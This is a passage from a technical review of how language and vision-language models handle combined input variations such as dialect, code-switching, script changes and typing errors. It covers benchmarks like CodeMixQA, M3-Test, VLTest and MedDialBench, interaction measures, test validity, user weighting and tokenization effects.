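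These scores can't show whether code-switching and transliteration interact. Testing that for Hindi would take four versions of each question: all Hindi in Devanagari, all Hindi in Latin letters, and the Hindi–English mixture in each script. CodeMixQA has only the two mixtures. The English original can't replace either missing version, because it contains no Hindi and already uses Latin letters. GPT-4.1 scores four points lower on the mixed questions than on the English ones, but the cause could be the mixing or simply the presence of Hindi. It might score even lower on questions entirely in Hindi.

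The tables do allow a different interaction to be calculated. In one method of mixing, GPT-5.2 kept English grammar and inserted words from the other language. In another, it kept the other language's grammar and inserted English words. Both exist in both scripts, so script and grammar are fully crossed. These are the changes in score when the text moves to Latin letters:

| Model | English grammar | Other language's grammar |
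|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.7 | +0.8 |

If script and grammar did not interact on the additive scale, switching to Latin letters would change each model's score by the same number of points with either grammar. On average over all 11 models, Latin letters lower the score by only 0.1 points more with the other language's grammar. The difference ranges from 2.1 points less for Llama to 1.5 points more for Qwen3 4B, and chance could explain much of that range. Script and grammar therefore show no consistent interaction, but this finding applies only to text that is already code-switched.

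The transliterated questions also differ from the originals in more than script. Native speakers rated how well a sample of the mixed questions kept the meaning of the English. On a five-point scale, the Hindi mixtures scored about 4.9 in Devanagari and between 4.1 and 4.7 in Latin letters, so changes in meaning may explain some of the lost correct answers. The raters also found inconsistent spelling in some of the model's romanised Marathi, which means that, as in ReDial, a condition meant to represent one variation contains a second.

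*CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) covered more languages but didn't vary the script. GPT-4 Turbo mixed English with one of 11 other languages by replacing words in benchmark questions with their equivalents from parallel translations. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 85.6% in English and averaged 85.4% when the other language was Spanish, French, German or Dutch, which all use Latin letters. It averaged 78.5% for the seven languages normally written in other scripts, including Hindi, Arabic and Tamil. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 14 points on those seven and nothing on the four European languages.

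Differences other than script could also help explain this gap. Yang and Chai point to word order, language family and the amount of training text. Nepali and Tamil, for example, are much rarer on the web than Spanish. In CodeMixQA, GPT-4.1 did no better on the same four Indian languages when they were written in Latin letters, which is a reason to doubt that script matters much, at least for that model. The gap also depends on the task. On arithmetic problems, GPT-4o lost 2.9 points with Hindi and 1.6 with Spanish.

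### Two scripts in one sentence

People don't always choose one script for a whole message. Sheth, Beniwal and Singh (2025), in *COMI-LINGUA*, collected Hindi–English sentences from news sites, official archives and earlier datasets, and made a point of including sentences that mix the two scripts. One of their examples begins "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" ("I have to go to the office tomorrow") and then switches to English to warn about traffic, with the word "traffic" itself in Devanagari. Language and script vary independently from word to word, so this one sentence contains all four combinations:

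| | Latin letters | Devanagari |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | kal, mujhe, hai | जाना ("go") |
| English | but, will, be, an, issue | ऑफिस ("office"), ट्राफिक ("traffic") |

Three annotators labelled the language and part of speech of each word, the names in each sentence and the language that supplied its grammar. They also corrected translations. The final set has 125,613 items across the five tasks. GPT-4o scored 92.7 out of 100 at naming the language of each word. But Sheth and colleagues report that all the models had trouble with English words written in Devanagari, such as कोड ("code"), which they often labelled as Hindi.

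That is the kind of error to expect if a model treats the script as a clue to the language. A model that relied only on script would label everything in Devanagari as Hindi and everything in Latin letters as English. It would be right about every word in two cells of the table and wrong about every word in the other two. With equal numbers of words in each cell, its accuracy would be 50% for each language and 50% for each script, so separate scores for language and script would not show the pattern. The errors would depend entirely on the combination of language and script, and no change of scale could remove that interaction.

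Sheth and colleagues describe the errors but do not give accuracy for each cell, so we do not know whether real models come close to this. The labels are also open to dispute. Hindi speakers use "office" and "traffic" so often that a model is not clearly wrong to label them as Hindi.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model often produced no output on sentences with very variable grammar or script. This may explain Gemini's results on naming a sentence's main language. When it named a language, it was almost always right (98.8% precision), but it found the correct answer for only 21.4% of the sentences. Sheth and colleagues didn't test the same sentences in a single script, so variable script may not be the cause of the missing output. Both models are also several generations old.

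Misspelling is harder to study in this collection because the team removed many fragments and noisy items, and the annotators gave typing errors, abbreviations and punctuation the same part-of-speech label. So researchers can't use those labels to check whether models made more mistakes on misspelled words in mixed-script sentences than in single-script ones.

Spelling did affect the translation scores. Six models translated the mixed sentences into Hindi, once in Devanagari and once in Latin letters. Without an example to follow, all six scored higher in Devanagari. Gemini, for instance, scored 56.9 in Devanagari and 28.9 in Latin letters. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, BLEU, which counts sequences of words that match a reference translation. Because romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling, a correct translation loses points whenever it spells a word differently from the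 reference. A tester who combines transliteration with any other variation will exaggerate the loss unless they accept several spellings of the right answer.

### Dialect and code-switching

None of the six teams measured how dialect and code-switching combine. Some of FLUKE's Singlish questions contain both because they include Malay words, but FLUKE has no versions that separate the grammar from the borrowed words. A full test could use questions in standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, each with and without English words. A second experiment could repeat all four versions in Latin letters.

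Even then, the tester would have to decide what counts as a dialect. CodeMixBench lists Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic as separate languages, as it does Chinese and Hokkien, which some people call a Chinese dialect. If someone switches from standard to Egyptian Arabic mid-sentence, removing the dialect also removes the switch. The tester can therefore vary dialect and code-switching independently only when the switch is into a third variety, such as English.

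### Counting features in human-written text

Another way to study combinations is to count the non-standard features in each item of human-written text and see whether models fail more often as the count rises. Lin and colleagues did a version of this with ReDial, comparing the number of dialect tokens they had identified in each prompt with GPT-4o's loss. The rank correlation had a strength of 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For a list of 12 well-known dialect words and markers, such as "finna" and "ain't", it was 0.26.

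Losses tended to be larger on prompts with more dialect features, but the correlation is weak and the features may not be the cause. A long prompt has room for more dialect features and may also be harder for other reasons. ReDial's planning problems, where GPT-4o lost most of its answers, list many steps, so the correlation may partly reflect the type of task. Comparing prompts of similar length within one task would be a better test.

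A count also treats all features equally and ignores which ones occur together. Suppose a model fails on half the prompts with two features. It may fail only when a phonetic spelling occurs next to a dropped verb, or it may fail on half the prompts with each pair of features. The relationship between count and failure could be the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, annotators would have to label dialect grammar, switches and misspellings separately in each prompt. A tester could then remove one feature at a time from the prompts that failed and run the model again.

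## How many inputs pass every single test and still fail on a combination?

Suppose a tester runs 100 questions through 400 combinations each, and 26 of the questions fail on eight combinations each. Then 208 of the 40,000 combined test records fail, or 0.5%, where a record is one answer to one question under one condition. This share estimates how often a user who combines variations will get a wrong answer. But 26% of the inputs fail under at least one combination, which matters to a developer who wants to know which requests are safe however the user writes them.

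A third measure is the share of factor pairs that show an interaction. Developers can use it to decide which variations to test together. It can be zero even when many inputs fail, since averages can hide individual failures.

### 400 combinations for every question

Wan and Wang designed M3-Test to measure both shares. They took 1,500 questions about images, 500 from each of three existing collections. They perturbed the images with blur, noise, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. They perturbed the questions with typing slips, neighbouring-key errors, character errors typical of scanned text (such as "3" for "e"), irregular spacing and punctuation, and random capitals. Each of the ten perturbations has four strengths, so every question has 20 image-only conditions, 20 question-only conditions and 400 that combine the two.

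Four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered every version, for a total of 2.6 million answers. The last three columns cover only the questions that a model answered correctly when clean and under all 40 single perturbations:

| Model | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: one perturbation | Accuracy: two perturbations | Questions that passed all single tests | Combined records that failed | Questions that failed some combination |
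|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 145 | 1.05% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1% | 67.9% | 66.6% | 550 | 0.30% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.5% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 540 | 0.51% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 658 | 0.42% | 25.8% |

The average accuracies do not show these failures. A single perturbation lowers Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by an average of 2.09 points, so under the additive rule, an image perturbation and a question perturbation together should lower it by 4.18 points. The observed drop is 4.19 points. For all four models, the average δ is between −0.1 and 0 points.

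The failures cluster on certain questions. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 combined failures fall on 155 of the 540 questions (29%), or about seven each. If they had been scattered at random, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one. In one case, the model correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question had a few scanning errors, but "Brown" when both were present.

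### Checking the failures

The rerun described earlier, which reproduced about 90% of the two Qwen models' failures, also repeated the clean and single-perturbation versions. For 148 of Qwen2.5-VL's 155 affected questions and 157 of Qwen3-VL's 170, at least one combination failed again while its clean and single-perturbation versions passed again. Counting only those questions lowers Qwen2.5-VL's share from 28.7% to 27.4% and Qwen3-VL's from 25.8% to 23.9%. The rerun included only a sample of the passes, so a second run of the whole grid would probably also find some new failures.

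Grading errors matter more for questions that failed only once, since a single wrong mark is enough to count them. A small Qwen model graded every answer that didn't exactly match a reference. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 of the single failures themselves and accepted 57 as valid. The others included four correct answers that the grader had rejected and six disputes over wording or format. Counting only questions that failed on two or more combinations still gives 21.9% of questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 20.4% for Qwen3-VL.

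### More tests mean more chances to fail

Each question has ten times as many combined tests as single-perturbation tests, so the 26–29% does not by itself measure interaction. Suppose a question has a 0.5% chance of failing on any altered version, whether it contains one perturbation or two. It then has a 0.995⁴⁰, or 82%, chance of passing all 40 single-perturbation tests, and a 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of failing at least one of 400 combined tests. Most questions would therefore pass every single-perturbation test and fail some combination, even though a second perturbation did not make failure more likely on any given test.

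Because Wan and Wang used identical edits in the single and combined tests, they can rule out that either edit alone was enough to cause a failure. But this doesn't show that a combination is riskier than another single edit would have been. Some questions may be so fragile that almost any new edit could change the answer.

Their results for smaller sets of combinations address the number of tests more directly. These are the shares of the same questions that fail at least one combined test, calculated from the published counts and discovery rates:

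| Combined tests per question | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 25 chosen at random | 12.4% | 11.3% |
| 25 with both perturbations at maximum strength | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| 100 with both perturbations at equal strength | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| 144 from three image and three question perturbations | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| All 400 | 28.7% | 25.8% |

The share more than doubles between 25 random tests and all 400, so much of the headline figure reflects the size of the test set. But 25 is fewer than the 40 single tests that these questions had already passed, and 11–12% of them still failed. The choice of perturbations matters too, since 144 tests with six perturbations find fewer affected questions than 100 tests with all ten. (The random tests skip versions that are identical to one already tested. An edit sometimes leaves a short question unchanged, so a question has 256 distinct versions on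 average instead of 441.)

A fully equal comparison would also need new single tests. The 540 and 658 questions passed all 40 single perturbations, but nobody knows how many would have failed on 25 more. A researcher could estimate this from the published answers by setting aside ten of the single perturbations and selecting the questions that pass the other 30. The researcher could then compare how many of these questions fail on those ten with how many fail on ten combinations of perturbations they had already passed. If the combinations caused more failures, the number of tests could not explain the difference.

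The failure rates per test don't suggest that combinations are especially likely to cause failures. On questions that all four models answered correctly in their clean form, Qwen2.5-VL failed 3.9% of the image-only tests and 2.0% of the question-only tests, but only 0.6% of the combined tests whose two parts all four models had passed. This comparison somewhat favors the combined tests, because questions on which models pass both parts tend to be less sensitive to changes.

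### Which combinations to run first

A developer who can't run all 400 combinations might start with the 25 in which both perturbations are at maximum strength. Of the questions that passed those 25 and every single test, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL still failed on at least one other combination. A weaker perturbation can cause a failure that a stronger one doesn't because Wan and Wang drew the edits separately for each strength. A typing slip at strength 3 may change an important word that the slips at strength 4 leave intact.

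They compared several ways of choosing 25 distinct combinations. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found:

| Method | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.7% | 40.3% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Pairwise covering array | 51.3% | 55.4% | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest combinations first | 60.7% | 67.5% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Order learned from other models | 65.9% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

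The covering array treats the type and strength of the image and question perturbations as four separate factors. It needs 25 rows, so it tests each pairing of an image perturbation with a question perturbation only once, often at a low strength. Testing the strongest combinations first also starts with one test of each pairing, but always at full strength, and it found more affected questions than the best of the 64 arrays in the study.

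To choose a testing order, Wan and Wang counted how many questions each combination had broken for the other three models on a separate set of images, then tested the most harmful combinations first. The gain over starting with the strongest combinations was 12.6 to 14.8 points for the Qwen models, but for BLIP-2 it was too small to distinguish from chance. The savings in model calls also depend on already having the other models' results. Screening about 300 questions and running 25 combinations on those that pass takes 10,000 to 13,000 calls, while collecting the other models' results from scratch takes 327,000 to 420,000.

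### Do the two effects interact or just add up?

A combination can break a question that survives each perturbation alone even if the two effects simply add up. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, separate these cases by using the scores that a model assigns to possible answers. The margin is the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gives under the combination. The model prefers the correct answer when the margin is positive. Adding the two effects predicts

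combined margin = image-only margin + text-only margin − clean margin.

Suppose the margin is 3 for the clean input and 1 under each of two perturbations alone. Each perturbation lowers the margin by 2, so if their effects add without interacting, the margin under both is −1 and the model answers wrongly. If the margin under each perturbation alone were 2, the predicted margin under both would be 1, and a wrong answer would mean that the combination lowered the margin by more than the two separate effects combined.

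Duan and colleagues applied this test to 84,768 interaction failures and found that the additive prediction was already negative for 83.5% of them, so only 16.5% needed an interaction to explain them. In the typical failure, the margin fell by slightly less than the sum of the two separate effects. A count of interaction failures therefore greatly overstates how often perturbations reinforce each other, although the user receives a wrong answer either way. Wan and Wang recorded only answers, so their 26–29% can't be divided this way.

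The failures come from six models, each trained for one of three tasks: matching captions to images, judging statements about pairs of images, and answering questions about images. For each model, the team took 100 inputs that it answered correctly and generated up to 500 altered images and 500 paraphrases of each. They tested the model on these separately and then on 1,000 combinations, starting with those in which both the image and the paraphrase had passed. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked that the correct answer had not changed and that the tested model had got it wrong. Without this check, the count of interaction failures would have been 29% higher. Human annotators agreed with about 90% to 95% of the confirmed failures in a sample, depending on the task.

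In VLTest, between 9.1% and 19.7% of the combined tests were interaction failures, and 98.2% of the inputs had at least one. These shares are much higher than in M3-Test, but the studies measure different populations. VLTest searches for failures with newly generated edits and requires its inputs to pass only the clean test, while M3-Test inputs must also pass all 40 single tests.

VLTest ran 1,000 tests of each kind, whereas M3-Test ran unequal numbers. It found that 75.7% of the inputs failed at least one image-only test, 71.0% failed at least one text-only test, and 98.2% had an interaction failure. The higher figure for combinations therefore doesn't come from running more tests, but it may come from making two changes to an input instead of one, as the margins suggest.

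The team also tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found interaction failures in 11% to 25% of combined tests. They repeated the relevant calls to those two models five times and accepted a result only if at least three agreed, which guards against most random failures.

### Patients who invent symptoms

In MedDialBench, the study of simulated patients introduced earlier, Luo and colleagues tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model questioned a patient, played by Claude Opus 4.5, and then gave a diagnosis. Each model faced 85 medical cases under 17 conditions, for a total of 7,225 dialogues. The conditions were a cooperative patient, five kinds of difficult behaviour at two levels of severity, and six pairs of severe behaviours.

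The losses below are averages over the five models, in percentage points. The last column is the observed accuracy divided by the multiplicative prediction:

| The patient | Sum of separate losses | Combined loss | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| invents symptoms and withholds facts | 32.2 | 38.6 | 0.81 |
| invents symptoms and is incoherent | 20.0 | 37.9 | 0.70 |
| invents symptoms and denies the illness | 32.7 | 41.4 | 0.78 |
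| withholds facts and dominates the conversation | 18.1 | 11.5 | 1.09 |
| withholds facts and is incoherent | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0.97 |
| withholds facts and denies the illness | 20.2 | 18.8 | 0.99 |

The three pairs with invented symptoms are worse than both the multiplicative and the additive rule predict, so the conclusion holds under either rule. Single tests can mislead. For example, incoherence alone raised average accuracy by 2.4 points, but combined with invented symptoms it produced the largest interaction in the study. An exception to the pattern is Gemini, whose ratio for invented symptoms with withheld facts works out at 1.04.

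When invented symptoms were combined with a second behaviour, models failed on 40.9% of the cases they had diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour alone. The other three pairs had failure rates of 11.1% to 15.6%. Chance may account for some of the failures, so the gap of at least 25 points is better evidence of an interaction than the 40.9% alone. Luo and colleagues don't report how many cases qualified, but models averaged 48 correct diagnoses with invented symptoms alone, so the average for each pair can't have been higher than that.

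In one case, the patient has a harmless form of vertigo triggered by changes in head position. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only invented symptoms or only withheld facts. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain. The fifth, Qwen, got it right after asking whether the dizziness had started when the patient rolled over in bed.

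### Counting pairs that interact

MedDialBench tests six of the ten possible pairs of its five severe patient behaviours, and three of those six are superadditive. The share of all pairs that interact could differ from half. Four of the ten include invented symptoms, so if only those interact, the share would be 40%. Adding harmless behaviours to the list would lower it further.

The count also depends on the rule. *ToolRobustBench* compares the success rate for each combination with the lower of the two single rates. For five selected pairs, average success was 44.8% at medium severity, compared with 62.1% for the weaker single condition. At high severity the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%, so by this rule the combination looks harder than its parts at both levels. Starting from the benchmark's average clean success of 97.9%, the additive rule predicts about 53% at medium severity and 3.5%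 at high severity. The combined loss is therefore larger than the sum of the single losses at medium severity and smaller at high severity. The team left out pairs with success rates close to zero, so the five are not a representative sample.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot-control model on pairs drawn from six perturbations, such as changed lighting and camera positions, with 2,000 trials per condition. They report a consistently negative "compositionality gap", which they define as a covariance among successful trials. In terms of the four success rates, the gap is negative exactly when the combined rate is below the multiplicative prediction. By that measure, the perturbations usually interacted. Fei and colleagues left reworded instructions out of the pairs because the model largely ignored its instructions, so the result gives no information about language.

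### Two variations in the same sentence

None of these figures is an estimate for dialect, code-switching and misspelling. M3-Test perturbs the wording of its questions in five ways but never applies two of them to the same question. Its misspelling edits also skip negations, question words and words shorter than four letters. Dialect grammar often changes such words, as when "How many miles did Lynn run?" becomes "How many miles Lynn run?"

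An image and a question are separate sources of information, while two linguistic variations alter the same sentence and may affect the same word. Interaction failures could therefore be more common than in M3-Test, or less common if both variations mostly harm the same questions. Inventing symptoms is even less like a linguistic variation, because it gives the model false evidence, whereas a misspelling changes only how the evidence is written.

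Liu and colleagues would face the same problem of unequal numbers of tests if they counted interaction failures in their individual answers for learners' English with typing errors. Each question has 11 conditions with one variation and 24 with both. If a question had a 1% chance of a random error on each run, it would have a 21% chance of failing at least one of the 24 combined tests through random error alone.

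## Do combined test inputs keep their meaning and resemble what people write?

Random error is not the only source of false interaction failures. The combined text may no longer have the same answer, because two edits that each leave the meaning intact can destroy it together. In this example, the question is who received the money:

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Tom was paid by Ann. | Tom |
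| Dialect grammar | Tom paid by Ann. | Tom |
| Typing error | Tom was paid b Ann. | Tom |
| Both | Tom paid b Ann. | Tom or Ann |

Suppose a test asks who received the money in "Tom was paid by Ann". The dialect version drops "was", but "by" still shows that the money came from Ann. The typing error shortens "by" to "b", but "was" still shows that Tom received the money. Both edits together produce "Tom paid b Ann", where a reader can take "b" for "by" or for a stray letter in "Tom paid Ann". If a model answers "Tom" for the original and for each single edit but "Ann" for the combination, the tester records an interaction failure, although the model's reading is reasonable.

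Such texts also distort averages. If 3% of questions become ambiguous only when both edits are present, the combined loss can grow by up to 3 points, making two variations with additive effects look superadditive.

### The order of the edits

The combined text can depend on which edit comes first. Suppose a tester wants to contract "do not" to "don't" and also add a typing error. If the typing error comes first and turns "not" into "nto", the contraction rule no longer finds "do not". The text then contains one variation, although the test condition calls for two. Applying the contraction first allows both edits. A language model that later rewrites the text in dialect may also correct typing errors already in it.

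Testing every order is expensive. For the 216 conditions that three perturbations at six levels produce in TestifAI, Arif and colleagues count 916 ordered tests, because two perturbations can occur in two orders and three in six:

1 + 15 + (2 × 75) + (6 × 125) = 916.

Many of these orders would produce identical texts, since edits to different words often don't affect each other. In TESTNAV, Arif and colleagues use one fixed order for each task, which is a sensible way to save work if the order matches how people write. Writers choose their grammar and words before they make typing errors, so keyboard errors belong at the end, where Liu and colleagues put them. Autocorrect acts after that and may change dialect words as well as typing errors. Whatever the order, the tester can compare the finished text with the original to confirm that every intended variation is still there.

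### Checking that the answer survives

Rules can protect the words that a question depends on. The typing-error generator MulTypo protects only numbers, so it could turn "by" into "b". Wan and Wang also protect question words, negations, words for quantity and direction, and any word shorter than four characters. Their typing errors keep the first and last letter of each word. These rules would have prevented the ambiguity about Tom and Ann, but a tester has to choose the protected words in advance. Another edit can then replace a protected word with one that isn't on the list. In "Lynn run berapa miles?", the Malay word "berapa" asks how many, and a list of English question words would leave it unprotected. Strict rules also make the text less realistic, because people mistype words like "not" and "how".

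Two annotators checked 300 of Wan and Wang's altered questions and accepted all of them as readable and unchanged in meaning. The sample was spread evenly over five kinds of text edit, four strengths and three source collections, but each question had only one kind of edit, so the check did not cover combinations. Wan and Wang also reviewed 71 failures, including some with combined edits, and found four with a problem in the input or in its eligibility for the test.

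An annotator who has seen the original may also be too generous. Someone who has just read "Tom was paid by Ann" will easily read "b" as "by". For FLUKE's four classification tasks, Otmakhova and colleagues used a stricter procedure with four annotators per text. Annotators first checked that the text contained the intended change and was still fluent, and 70–90% of texts passed for most types of modification. Annotators then chose the answer without knowing the original one, and the team discarded texts that they marked "not sure". "Tom paid b Ann" would probably fail this second check.

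Combined modifications would cause more texts to fail an audit than FLUKE's single modifications did. If 80% of texts passed after each of two edits and the failures were independent, only 64% would pass after both. The texts that passed would probably be those with milder changes, so a strict audit could make a model look more robust than it is.

A language model can check the texts when there are too many for people to read. In VLTest, Duan and colleagues had a judge model decide whether an altered input still had the original answer before it saw the tested model's output. The judge rejected 22.5% of the apparent failures on combined inputs, 19.7% because of the combined input alone. These figures don't measure how often combining edits destroys the meaning, because some of the rejected outputs were correct answers missing from the reference list, and because the judge examined only apparent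 failures. If a combination changed the correct answer and the model still gave the old one, the test counted it as a pass.

Similarity scores are easy to compute, but they are a poor guide to whether an altered question still has the same answer. Deleting one letter from "by" barely changes chrF, the score based on shared sequences of characters, while a dialect rewrite that keeps the meaning can change it a lot. TESTNAV also calculates fidelity for a whole condition at once, so a few ruined questions have little effect on the score. Arif and colleagues found a similar problem with images in TestifAI, where pictures with the same quality score could be recognizable or unrecognizable.

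A tester can still use these scores to exclude badly degraded inputs, and TestifAI lets users set a threshold for this. Someone has to inspect examples to choose the threshold, and a strict one will remove genuine writing that differs from the standard. Limiting the number of variations can't replace the threshold, because Arif and colleagues report in TESTNAV that fidelity doesn't fall steadily as perturbations are added. One strong edit may do more damage than three mild ones.

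### Human accuracy on the same texts

The most direct check is to ask people the altered questions and count their correct answers. No study appears to have done this for any combination of dialect, code-switching and misspelling.

The closest evidence covers only one variation. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), six people with native or near-native English tried to restore sentences in which a program had replaced letters with similar-looking characters. Even at a disturbance level of 80%, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. At a 93% recovery rate, about 30% of five-letter words would still contain an error if the errors were scattered at random. The experiment didn't test whether people could answer questions about the text.

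A human baseline for combinations needs the same four conditions as the model's test. Suppose people answer 95% of clean questions correctly, 94% in dialect and 93% with typing errors. If they get 92% right with both, their δ is zero, and ambiguous text is unlikely to explain a large interaction in the model. If they get 80% right, their δ is −12 points, and the texts could explain a similar result for the model.

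Each reader should see only one version of a question, since the clean version would give away the meaning of the others. Readers also need to know the language variety they are judging. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that many English speakers have difficulty understanding African American English, so a panel unfamiliar with it would wrongly reject valid texts.

### Would anyone write this?

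A reworded test input can keep the same correct answer and still not resemble what people write. Most of the models that Lin and colleagues tested did better on dialect generated by rules than on the dialect that speakers wrote for ReDial. A test that combines rule-generated dialect with typing errors may therefore understate how much performance drops for real dialect speakers.

Generated misspellings also leave out many of the changes people make. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which examined several public text collections, found that human-written and machine-generated changes differ greatly. People repeat letters, use emoticons and respell words by sound, and some respellings add a meaning, as in "democRATs". But human-written changes are not always clear to other people. In *NoisyHate* (2023), a set of human-written spelling changes for testing content moderation, human checkers accepted about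 78% of the examples as high quality.

Other choices may make a test harsher than ordinary use. Liu and colleagues imitated only the lowest level of English, with up to seven typing errors for every ten words. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests models on altered French, puts typing errors in 5% or 10% of the words. Its testers also chose these rates, so they don't establish what is normal, but the gap shows how much a test's severity depends on its designers.

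There is evidence that MulTypo's errors look natural, but it doesn't show whether an error rate of 0.7 is realistic. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, at least 15 people per language judged 15 sentences altered by MulTypo and 15 altered without regard to the keyboard layout. For English, they judged an average of 10 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. Each set of 15 contained five sentences at each of three error rates, and the published average combines all three. The average would be 10 if everyone accepted all the sentences at the two lower rates and rejected all five at 0.7. The participants also didn't judge typing errors in learners' English.

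*How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) takes more care over naturalness. A language model drafted simplified phrases like those of beginner and intermediate speakers, and the researchers edited them by hand. To imitate people with limited English, they combined such phrases with spelling errors, because these writers "presumably" make both kinds of error. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often the errors occur together.

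### How often variations occur together

There seems to be no published count of how often dialect, code-switching and misspelling occur together in real prompts. Liu and colleagues write that learners' English and typing errors often occur together, but they give no rate. Such a count could be made from the data used in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of non-native English that draws on about 112,000 English and 62,000 Chinese prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations. However, the study keeps only the first message of each conversation, filters prompts by length and concentrates on writing tasks, so a count from its selection would not represent all use.

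To measure how often variations occur together, annotators would have to label every variation in the same prompts, because separate counts would not be enough. If 10% of prompts contain dialect grammar and 20% contain typing errors, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It would be 2% if the two were independent, but they may not be, since people who write casually may use more dialect and also proofread less.

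Without such frequencies, an average over test conditions does not show how often a model fails for users. TestifAI's overall score gives every condition equal weight. Of the 216 conditions counted above, 125 contain all three perturbations and only one is clean, so the score represents users who combine all three 58% of the time and write clean text less than 0.5% of the time.

ChatGPT-5.2's results on MMLU show how much the weights matter. The error rates below come from Liu and colleagues' test of standard English and the English of Arabic-speaking beginners, with typing errors at a rate of 0.7. The weights for the two services are invented:

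| Condition | Wrong answers | Equal weights | Service with mostly fluent users | Service for beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 14.3% | 25% | 80% | 5% |
| Second-language English | 31.2% | 25% | 10% | 45% |
| Typing errors | 19.2% | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 25% | 2% | 45% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **25%** | **17%** | **32%** |

The model and its test results are the same in all three cases, but the overall error rate is almost twice as high for the beginners' service as for the fluent users. A developer who knows the users can replace the equal weights with measured ones, but the estimate still assumes that people in every condition ask the same questions. A beginner is unlikely to ask a chatbot about professional law in English, so the developer also needs test questions like the ones beginners ask.

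## Why do variations interact, and does training on one protect against several?

A combined test can show that variations interact without showing why. The cause matters to a developer trying to fix the model because it affects whether training on one variation should help with another. Two variations may harm performance in the same way, for example by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. Or each may remove a different clue to the meaning, and the model may cope with losing either clue but not both. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations on combinations of dialect, code-switching and misspelling, so their predictions for the sign of δ are conjecture.

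### Broken tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole and breaks rare or misspelled words into pieces. In an example from Srivastava and Chiang's *We're Calling an Intervention* (2024), "coffee" is a single token, but "cofee" becomes "co", "fe" and "e". The model has to map these three pieces to the same meaning as the single token.

Dialect spelling has a similar effect. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, show how the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2 splits a German question, "Is it raining today?":

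| Version | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard German | Regnet es heute | Reg + net, es, heute |
| One letter changed | Regnet es helte | Reg + net, es, hel + te |
| South Tyrolean dialect | Regnts heinte | Reg + nt + s, he + inte |

With either the changed letter or the dialect form, the tokenizer no longer produces the token "heute" ("today"). Over a larger set of matched sentences, standard German averaged 1.78 tokens per word, the dialects 1.88, and standard German with random letter errors in a quarter of its words 1.96. For Italian, the averages were 1.82 for the standard language, 2.14 for the dialects, and 1.98 for the standard language with letter errors.

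A shared route doesn't settle the sign of the interaction. Suppose extra tokens are the only thing that lowers accuracy, and *L*(*f*) is the loss when a question has *f* extra tokens. If dialect adds *a* tokens and misspelling adds *b*, then

δ = *L*(*a*) + *L*(*b*) − *L*(*a* + *b*).

If one extra token lowers the score by 10 points and two lower it by 15, δ is +5 points. This could happen if the answer depends on one word, such as "heute", because the model can lose that word's token only once. If one extra token lowers the score by 2 points and two lower it by 9, δ is −5 points. The combination is therefore subadditive if each extra token adds less loss than the one before, and superadditive if it adds more.

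Some indirect evidence supports acceleration. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, kept every character of a prompt and changed only how it was split into tokens, for example by giving the model "time" as "ti" and "me", so any loss comes from the tokens. Averaged over six tasks and 27 languages, random splits lowered each model's score relative to its normal value, by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the text into single characters lowered the scores by 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively.

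The new splits hurt performance more on text that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. In a regression on English multiple-choice questions, which controlled for whether the model had answered the normal version correctly, each additional token per word in the normal text cut the odds of a correct answer after re-splitting by about two-thirds. Languages with more fragmented text were also more sensitive. If dialect spelling makes text fragile in the same way, a typing error should do more harm in dialect than in standard text, which would make δ negative. But words that break into many pieces are usually rare, and languages with fragmented text often have little training data, so the fragmentation itself may not cause the fragility.

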